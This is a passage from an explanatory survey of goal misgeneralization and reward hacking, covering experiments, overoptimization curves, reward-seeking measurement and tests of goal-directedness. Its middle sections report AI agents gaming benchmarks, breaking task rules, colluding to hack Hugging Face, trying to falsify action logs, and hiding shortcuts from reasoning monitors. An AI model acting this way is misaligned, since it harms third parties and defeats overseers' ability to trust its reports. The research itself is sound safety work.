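In another of their experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it in 25-step games, where monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples, even though shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained in 100-step games had experienced the game without monsters, and they switched to apples as intended.

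Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior alone. An agent shows it when it is capable of the intended task in a new setting but acts in a way that fits some other goal. The agent doesn't need to represent that goal or want anything. The definition is therefore easy to apply to any kind of system, but a case of goal misgeneralization isn't by itself evidence for the inner search that Hubinger and colleagues described. Langosco and colleagues likewise say that their results don't demonstrate such a search.

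In their language-model example, they gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when it was given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, its first reply was "What's 6?" One could say that Gopher had the goal of asking a question before answering, but a copied pattern explains this reply just as well.

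### Language models that always choose A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned 1,266 school math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training data and randomly placed in the other. They then tested both groups of models on 135 new questions with the correct answer randomly placed.

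If the answer is always A, the correct letter has zero entropy, and a model can earn full reward without reading the question. Many models learned to do this. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 67 percent on the test after ordinary training. After training on the biased data, it chose A 99 percent of the time and scored 26 percent, about what guessing would give. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82 to 31 percent. But larger Qwen models kept high accuracy after the same biased training, so neither size nor mathematical skill alone predicts which models will take the shortcut.

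Some models still worked out the right answer before choosing the wrong letter. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5 3B's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option in 66 percent of test questions, compared with 6 percent after ordinary training. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, put the figure at 19 percent. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but by both measures the reasoning carried information about the right answer that the model didn't use when choosing.

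The preference for option A carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the biased versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 72 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent for the ordinary versions. Mishra and colleagues also gave the biased model a choice between a harmful action and honest work. It chose the harmful action in 84 percent of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. The model had learned to prefer a letter, which could be mistaken for bad values if the harmful action were always option A.

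Further training with random answer positions removed the bias from some models but not others. After 200 more steps, two of the three biased versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84 percent of the questions from other subjects. A model can therefore recover much of its accuracy on the retrained task and still favor A on other subjects.

A language model can also carry over a proxy from earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a model that moved through a small grid world. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal. When the key had no use, the model was still drawn to it in 75 percent of cases. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That would make it similar to Langosco's key collector, except that nobody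 had trained this model to collect keys for the task.

### Choosing among policies a model already contains

In the experiments described so far, training might have taught a network something new or brought out something already there. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, isolated the second possibility. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to respond to science questions in two ways, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labeled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the reverse. The model began each response by naming Alice or Bob, each about half the time.

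Then they rewarded correct answers to A-labeled questions only, and the model became Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A-labeled questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B-labeled ones. Training on B-labeled questions had the opposite effect. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them; training had only changed which policy it expressed.

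Their mathematical model of this process adds something to the earlier account of selection. Suppose a network is a mixture of fixed policies, policy i has weight w_i and average reward r_i, and R is the average reward of the whole mixture. If gradient ascent adjusts the weights through a softmax function, the standard way for a network to turn scores into probabilities, then

rate of change of ln(w_i / w_j) = w_i(r_i − R) − w_j(r_j − R)

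If policies i and j both earn the highest possible reward r\*, this equals (w_i − w_j)(r\* − R), which is positive as long as i is more common than j and some worse policy remains. So when the target and a proxy earn equal reward, training increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. In the earlier example, where sweetness-seekers and nourishment-seekers left equally many offspring, their shares didn't change.

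Barzdukas and colleagues also built a model that behaved differently on tasks dated 2025, 2026 and 2027. Training it on 2025 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on later ones. Training it on 2026 tasks then fixed its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks. If a developer kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks, it would still fail on the next year's. The researchers planted these policies deliberately, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but don't measure how often ordinary training produces them.

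### How much optimization a reward model can take

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied how strongly training optimized the proxy, which none of the experiments above had done. They produced the first measured curves of how a proxy score and a "gold" score change as optimization increases.

Measuring the true target required rating far more answers than people could, so the researchers replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold score. They used this gold model to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those comparisons. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's score and checked the results with the gold model.

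They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They measured the amount of optimization by

d = √KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy, in natural-log units. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9, or 8.5 bits, and a d of 2.4. Measured from its starting level, the gold score closely followed these formulas:

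best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at first, and β describes how fast its errors reduce that benefit. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better curves.

The formulas imply that the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that d. Since KL is d squared, the gains disappear at four times the peak's KL under best-of-n sampling and at about seven times under reinforcement learning. These ratios assume that the curves keep their shape that far out.

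The quantity d measures how much optimization has taken place, not what it achieved. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger d than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so equal values of d don't imply equal improvement under the two methods.

The experiment also provides little evidence about goals inside the network. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and optimizes only by selecting among its answers, yet the gold score still falls. Reinforcement learning optimizes the model itself, but the model may just have learned a style that the proxy scores too highly.

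Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), adding errors to a quarter of the training labels, and found the same pattern. When they combined several proxies and either penalized disagreement among them or used the lowest score, the fall almost disappeared under best-of-n sampling and shrank under reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such combinations reduce the problem without eliminating it, because reward models often share the same errors.

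The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. Quality again rose and then fell as KL increased, and it often began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete.

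### Populations that evolve under changing tests

In Gao's experiment the proxy stayed fixed, but developers improve their tests over time and build new models from the ones that did well. Eicher (2026) simulated this process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each model in the simulation is a collection of what Eicher calls beliefs, not a neural network. Each belief has a true value and a test signal, which is how good it looks to an evaluator. Models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

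A belief counts as deceptive if its true value is negative but its test signal is positive. If the two quantities are jointly normal with averages of zero and correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The initial share of deceptive beliefs is 25 percent when ρ is 0 and still 10 percent when ρ is 0.8. Selection by test score removes beliefs that look bad, so deceptive ones can become more common. With ρ at 0, their share rose to 35 percent.

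Copying can only spread existing combinations of beliefs, so mutation gave selection more ways to improve the score in Eicher's runs. When beliefs could mutate, strong selection raised the average test score from about 0.70 to 0.96, but the models' true value stayed slightly below zero.

Eicher then changed the evaluators. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the population's average true value by 0.06 when nothing else changed. Gradually increasing the correlation between test signal and true value reduced deception but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation worked best. True value rose by 0.12, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 9 percentage points, and test scores stayed about the same.

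Eicher describes this as a synergy, but the simulation didn't test the changes in pairs, so one pair might account for most of the benefit. The simulation separates looking good from being good across a whole population, but it can't distinguish a habit from a goal because its models have neither. A "deceptive" belief in the simulation is one with a positive number and a negative number attached, and the models have no representation of being tested.

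### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Real language models may know a good deal about how developers test them, which makes reward-seeking possible. Reward-seeking is harder to detect than coin-seeking. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves well in every test, and researchers have no object like the coin that they can move to separate the two goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's beliefs about the grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

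The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that presented a grader's preference as fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, so a copy that changed its behavior couldn't simply be imitating what it had read.

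Teaching a single belief didn't work. Suppose a model learns that graders prefer one style of code and starts writing in that style. It might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each copy two opposing preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative. Another learned the reverse. Their measure is

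grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second

A positive gap means behavior follows the grader, and a negative one means it follows the other party. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], because a rate p near 0 or 1 has little room to change.

They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. They chose three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The possible authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions required 36 trained copies per checkpoint.

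Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from early to late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had increased the grader's influence rather than the model's general readiness to follow anyone's preferences. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

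They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish the job without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
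|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. After reading that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept the promise. In a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

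To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

Redwood Research supplied two more models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor on one style choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods these models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more broadly sensitive to what graders reward.

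A fixed habit can't easily explain a gap of 78 points. The two late copies started from the same checkpoint, and the documents differed in which authority wanted which behavior. Something in the network must represent what the grader wants and influence the network's actions. This is stronger evidence of a represented goal than an agent running past a coin, but it doesn't show why the grader matters to the model. The model might pursue approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining that would change some other goal. The measure counts both as reward-seeking.

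The trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints had not had the safety training given to released models. Training on the documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may not care about the grader or may have failed to recall the documents during the task, which happened fairly often in some of the evaluations. A more capable model might also recognize that someone had planted the belief and hide how it would otherwise behave.

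## Observations of AI systems under evaluation and in use

The contrastive-beliefs experiment needed more than a hundred specially trained copies of a model to separate the grader's preferences from everyone else's. Ordinary tests and paid work sometimes separate a score from the user's real aim by accident. Records of these cases are cruder evidence but far more plentiful.

### Cheating that turned up in ordinary tests

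The US standards agency NIST looked for cheating in records of agent evaluations that evaluators had collected for other purposes. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported. In some cases, the agent solved a task using information it wouldn't have had in the real situation the test was meant to imitate. NIST also lists earlier findings by others that some models had rewritten the tests or the scoring code, and that others had looked up benchmark answers online. When the testing company Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many of those benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

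The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defined as going outside the task's scope or breaking an explicit rule. All five leading models cheated without being prompted to, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An AI monitor reviewed the reasoning and actions from each run. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

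Misread instructions can't explain all of the cheating. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took those actions, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterward, they called it wrong less than half the time. These answers are weaker evidence about motive, because a model's later comments may have little to do with what produced the behavior.

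Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that his team first noticed cheating when the center was testing whether AI agents could complete real projects from freelancing sites. For instance, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

### How often agents cheat when they can

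To compare models, researchers build tasks that give models a chance to cheat and count the runs in which they do. They design these tests partly so that a model can score well without achieving the task's aim, but they tell the agent only to do the task.

The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such results in late 2026. It counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a loophole to score well without genuinely completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios:

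| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so capable agents don't inevitably cheat often. But even the lowest rate matters if agents get many chances to cheat each day, as Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent has a 0.8 percent probability of cheating at each opportunity, independent of the others, it has about a 55 percent probability of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

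An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in all of them or often in one. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would average 4 percent, almost the same as the two Claude models. That pattern would suggest a narrow habit, while occasional cheating in every scenario would suggest a more general tendency.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on which opportunities to cheat a test offers. On CheatBench, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety released in fall 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, but it was 11 percent instead of 4.1. The next lowest rate was 39 percent, and Grok had the highest at 78 percent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 older models tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the work. Their rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent and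 varied sharply with the type of post-training. Rates from these tests are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but they don't estimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be exploited that way, which was unintentional. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

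The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, later spent six days at OpenAI with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead says the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

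METR's case rests partly on the agents having little use for an answer key. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they lacked a way to make a flag look legitimately obtained. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag. They expected it to reject any flag obtained in an unintended way.

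The rest of the evidence comes from METR's collection of more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Agents discussed searching Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would show how the scorer worked. Most of the tasks one leading coordinator assigned were about making a cheat look legitimate. Activity also fell when the break-in produced nothing useful about scoring, but this is weak evidence because many agents had stopped running at about the same time, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

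The agents were trying to fool a check that didn't exist. OpenAI hadn't set up any review of how agents got their flags, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags. Their behavior followed the grading they expected. The contrastive-beliefs experiment deliberately planted such expectations, but it also had a comparison group that expected the opposite. ExploitGym had no comparison group that expected a lenient scorer, so we can't say how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face anyway.

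Pursuit of a high score also doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task in order to get information for the others. However, the agents that recruited them often chose ones with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that its recruit's score was already lost. An agent that cared only about its own score might therefore have thought it was giving up nothing.

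METR found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the message board took part. METR also describes one agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious.

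METR is fairly cautious about its findings. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view too readily, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model that METR couldn't query. The investigation also didn't cover how training had produced the behavior. The conclusion that the agents wanted to understand the scorer seems solid to the extent that their written reasoning is reliable, but why a passing score mattered to them remains unknown.

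There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning. At least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small, successful tests of a way to do it. Yet the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full record could have read that too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning.

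### How a penalty can spoil the evidence

Cheating is much harder to recognize without written reasoning. Terminal-Wrench is a dataset of runs in which coding agents pass an automatic checker by exploiting it. The agents were instructed to look for exploits, so the dataset can't show how often they do this unprompted. But it does show how closely a run that only satisfies the checker can resemble honest work.

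In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) report how well AI judges spotted 3,632 of these exploits when allowed to wrongly flag 5 percent of honest runs. The judges caught 82 percent when they could read everything, including the instruction to cheat. They caught 62 percent after another model had removed the instruction and reworded the agents' messages to leave out explicit references to hacking. They caught 44 percent when the agents' messages were blanked out, leaving only commands and their results. Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector without any of the agents' messages, and it caught 23 percent. The exploits it missed were mostly listing, searching and reading files, which honest agents routinely do.

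An accident at Google shows how training can degrade this source of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

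During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by how often it openly discussed shortcuts would have missed this and thought it was improving quickly. The three figures count different things (words, features of solutions and shortcuts), so they can't be combined into one total.

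We can use the last pair of figures to estimate how much information about shortcuts the reasoning lost during training. Suppose one solution in ten is a shortcut, both before and after training, and the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. An observer then has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether a solution is a shortcut. Checking whether the reasoning mentions one removes 0.382 bits of that uncertainty at the start of training but only 0.247 at the end. Among solutions with no mention of a shortcut, the share that are shortcuts rises from 1.2 to 3.9 percent.

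The model could have stopped mentioning its shortcut without wanting to hide it. If training penalizes a solution that mentions its shortcut but not one that takes the same shortcut silently, mentions covary negatively with reward, and the Price equation implies that mentions will become rarer. The shortcut itself may still increase reward. This is a causal Goodhart failure because the mentions were only a sign of the shortcut, and removing them left the shortcut in place.

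In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes it unlikely that they would have declined anyway, though the evidence comes from only two runs. The result agrees with OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that penalizing models for thinking about exploits didn't stop most of the misbehavior and led them to conceal their intent. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning, and Google also avoids it.

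### Unclear motives and unreported cases

Records like these show that, in practice, a system's score can differ from how well it does what users want, and controlled tests measure how often this happens on particular sets of tasks. Such evidence rarely shows why it happens. An agent that fakes a 3D rendering might be trying to get the work accepted, repeating a habit of producing whatever looks finished, or misreading a request for a model as a request for a picture, and the delivered file would be the same in each case.

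An agent's response to a change in its instructions is more informative, but it can still be ambiguous. Mazeika says that a plain instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduces cheating. This could happen because the agent had misunderstood what the user wanted, or because it wanted a high score and took the instruction as a sign that someone would check.

*Why do models task game* reports experiments that changed what a model believed about its situation. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. A crude habit wouldn't vary with all of these, so habit isn't the whole explanation, at least for this model. Gray Swan describes cheating as a habit that models often learn in training. That may be true of many of the models on its tracker, but the rates alone can't confirm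 it.

Reported incidents are also not a random sample. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws on three sources. One of them, METR's own capability evaluations, supplied 18 cases, and METR left out some of the other cheating attempts it found there. In 25 of the collected incidents, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear in the collection.

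METR has urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. To calculate how often agents cheat when they can, the companies would also have to count the runs in which an agent could have cheated but didn't.

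## Tests for whether a system is optimizing, and for what

The simplest way to look for a system's target is to find the outcome that its behavior carries the most information about. This method would wrongly attribute a target to a thermometer, which steers nothing, and would miss the target of a perfect thermostat, whose behavior carries no information about the temperature because it keeps the temperature constant.

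The method also can't distinguish a target from anything correlated with it. In the world where sweetness and nourishment agree nine times in ten, suppose one agent eats every sweet food and no others, while another judges nourishment directly but gets one food in ten wrong at random. Both agents' choices carry 0.531 bits about nourishment.

### Telling a proxy from a target by watching

Conditional mutual information distinguishes these two agents. I(action; nourishment | sweetness) is the average number of bits an agent's action gives us about nourishment when we already know whether the food is sweet. It is zero for the sweet-eater, because sweetness alone determines whether it eats.

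| Agent | Bits about nourishment | Bits about nourishment, given sweetness | Bits about sweetness, given nourishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats sweet foods | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Eats nourishing foods | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Eats nourishing foods, with one random error in ten | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 |

All of the evidence comes from the one food in ten where sweetness and nourishment disagree. An observer who watches 29 foods has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of these. If the two disagreed only once in 1,000 foods, the observer would need to watch about 3,000 foods for the same chance, and even an agent that never misjudged nourishment would score only 0.011 bits. If they never disagreed, every agent would score zero, and an observer could not tell the agents apart however many foods they watched.

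A positive score doesn't show that a system is optimizing. A laboratory instrument that prints whether each food is nourishing also has 0.469 bits of conditional information, but it doesn't use that information to choose food.

### Why watching isn't enough

An agent can pass the conditional test without following nourishment. Suppose ripening makes a fruit nourishing and also turns it red, and an agent eats whatever is red. Its actions carry 0.469 bits about nourishment given sweetness, the same as if it followed nourishment. The score would drop to zero if an observer also conditioned on color. But observers can condition only on what they thought to measure, and there may always be another hidden cause.

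An experimenter can get around this by dyeing the fruit at random, which breaks the link between color and ripeness, along with any link through causes nobody has thought of. If the agent keeps eating red fruit, color is influencing its choices.

Eating dyed fruit doesn't settle what the agent is after, because an agent that wanted nourishment and used redness as its best clue would also eat the first dyed fruit. The experimenter has to continue the test long enough for the agent to discover that red no longer means ripe. A nourishment-seeker that can learn will then stop following the color, while a color-seeker has no reason to stop. But an agent that can't learn will also keep eating red fruit, whatever it was selected for.

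### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a scrambling test that compares how well a system survives with and without its information about its surroundings. The experimenter can also remove only part of that information by making some states of the surroundings indistinguishable to the system. They call the least information that leaves survival unchanged "semantic information".

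In one worked model, food is equally likely to be at any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one place of itself, so it gains nothing from knowing which of the middle three places holds the food. It only needs to know whether the food is far left, far right or nearby, which takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are correlation with the food's location that doesn't affect whether the agent survives.

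The test correctly excludes some things that maintain themselves. A hurricane sustains itself by drawing energy from warm water, but moving it to a different patch of warm ocean barely changes its chances of surviving the next hour. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the test to simulated foragers and found that they could lose some of their information with little effect on how long they lived, but once it dropped below a threshold, their lifetimes fell steadily with every further loss.

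The test's weak point is its assumption that the system's target is survival. The *E. coli* in the information-rate experiments swam up a gradient of a chemical that was nearly useless to them as food. Scrambling their information about that chemical would hardly have affected their survival, so the test would have found almost no semantic information in cells that were steering quite efficiently. An experimenter can replace survival with another outcome, but the result then shows which information matters for that outcome, which may not be the one the system is steering toward.

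### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, and a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time and choosing left gets it 30 percent. The experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the opposite way three times in four, and gives it enough trials to notice. Choosing left is now better. If the mouse switches to left, its choice depends on what the choice leads to.

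A further test separates ends from means. The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, for instance by handing it out at random. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. The same method directly tests for a proxy in the food example. The experimenter lets the agent learn that sweet foods no longer nourish it, then moves them. If the agent still follows the sweet foods, it wants sweetness for its own sake.

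Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure built from such experiments identifies every decision in a system and the outcomes each decision serves. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the experimenter can change how any variable responds to its causes, and that the agents know about each change and respond in the best possible way. The procedure can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For example, it mistakes a person and a robot working toward the same goal for a single agent.

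The test can expose incentives that a designer has overlooked. One proposal for safer content recommenders was to reward them for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that they would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers would usually fit such a model to data about past users. If people responded differently to recommendations, the data would differ, and so would the predicted clicks and the trained policy. By this test, the recommender is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its reward does not explicitly include them.

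Surprisingly, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. It does count as an optimizer under Flint's definition, because it restores the room's temperature after someone opens a window. A network with frozen weights also usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as the agent, not the trained network. This seems to fit language models less well, since they can adapt to what they read without any change in their weights. The contrastive-beliefs experiment was close to a test of this kind, since it changed a model's beliefs about how its actions would be rewarded and checked whether its behavior changed accordingly.

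### Scoring a proposed goal

A different approach is to propose a goal and see how well it predicts behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. For a proposed utility function, they imagine agents that pursue it with every degree of competence. For a single decision, such an agent takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a)

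When β is zero the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is how much better the best-fitting β predicts the real agent's actions than random guessing does:

score = max over β of the average of log₂ [predicted probability of the action taken × number of available actions]

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits for wanting cheese, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. The score is zero for any outcome that the agent's actions can't affect, so a thermometer scores zero for the goal of warm weather.

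A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. Like mutual information, the score doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it, but the problem is easier to fix here. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than random.

In the food example, the score depends on what the observer thinks the agent can perceive. If the sweet-eater can detect nourishment directly, its choices score 1 bit for the goal of sweetness and 0.531 bits for the goal of nourishment, which favors sweetness. If it can only taste, eating every sweet food is the best policy for either goal, and both goals score 1 bit. The observer then has to decide whether the agent failed to pursue nourishment or pursued it as well as its senses allowed.

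A theorem in the same work makes proxies even harder to rule out. If an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, its best score for that variable is at least as high as its best score for the outcome. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore score at least as high for tomorrow's intermediate step. This helps detect long-range goals early, but it also means a high score for an intermediate step can't show that the agent wants that step for its own sake.

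MacDermott and colleagues tested the score on agents in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As an agent acted more randomly, its score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal area, an agent that reached it perfectly got a lower score for that goal, because more policies would have reached it without optimizing for it. But when they searched over many possible utility functions, they still found one for which the agent scored high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so it appeared to be optimizing for that part in particular.

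Low scores can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measured how well models could do the separate parts of a task, then compared their performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. The gap is a better measure of unwillingness than the raw failure rate, though a model may also fall short because it is bad at combining skills.

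### Comparing outcomes with and without the agent

Most of the tests so far are behavioral. Bits of optimization measure results by comparing outcomes when the agent is present with outcomes when something else is in its place. This works in the case where mutual information fails. Suppose a water bath's temperature varies around its set point with a standard deviation of 2 degrees when the thermostat is off and 0.1 degrees when it is on, and both distributions are normal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is 3.6 bits, even if the heater's output carries almost no information about the temperature.

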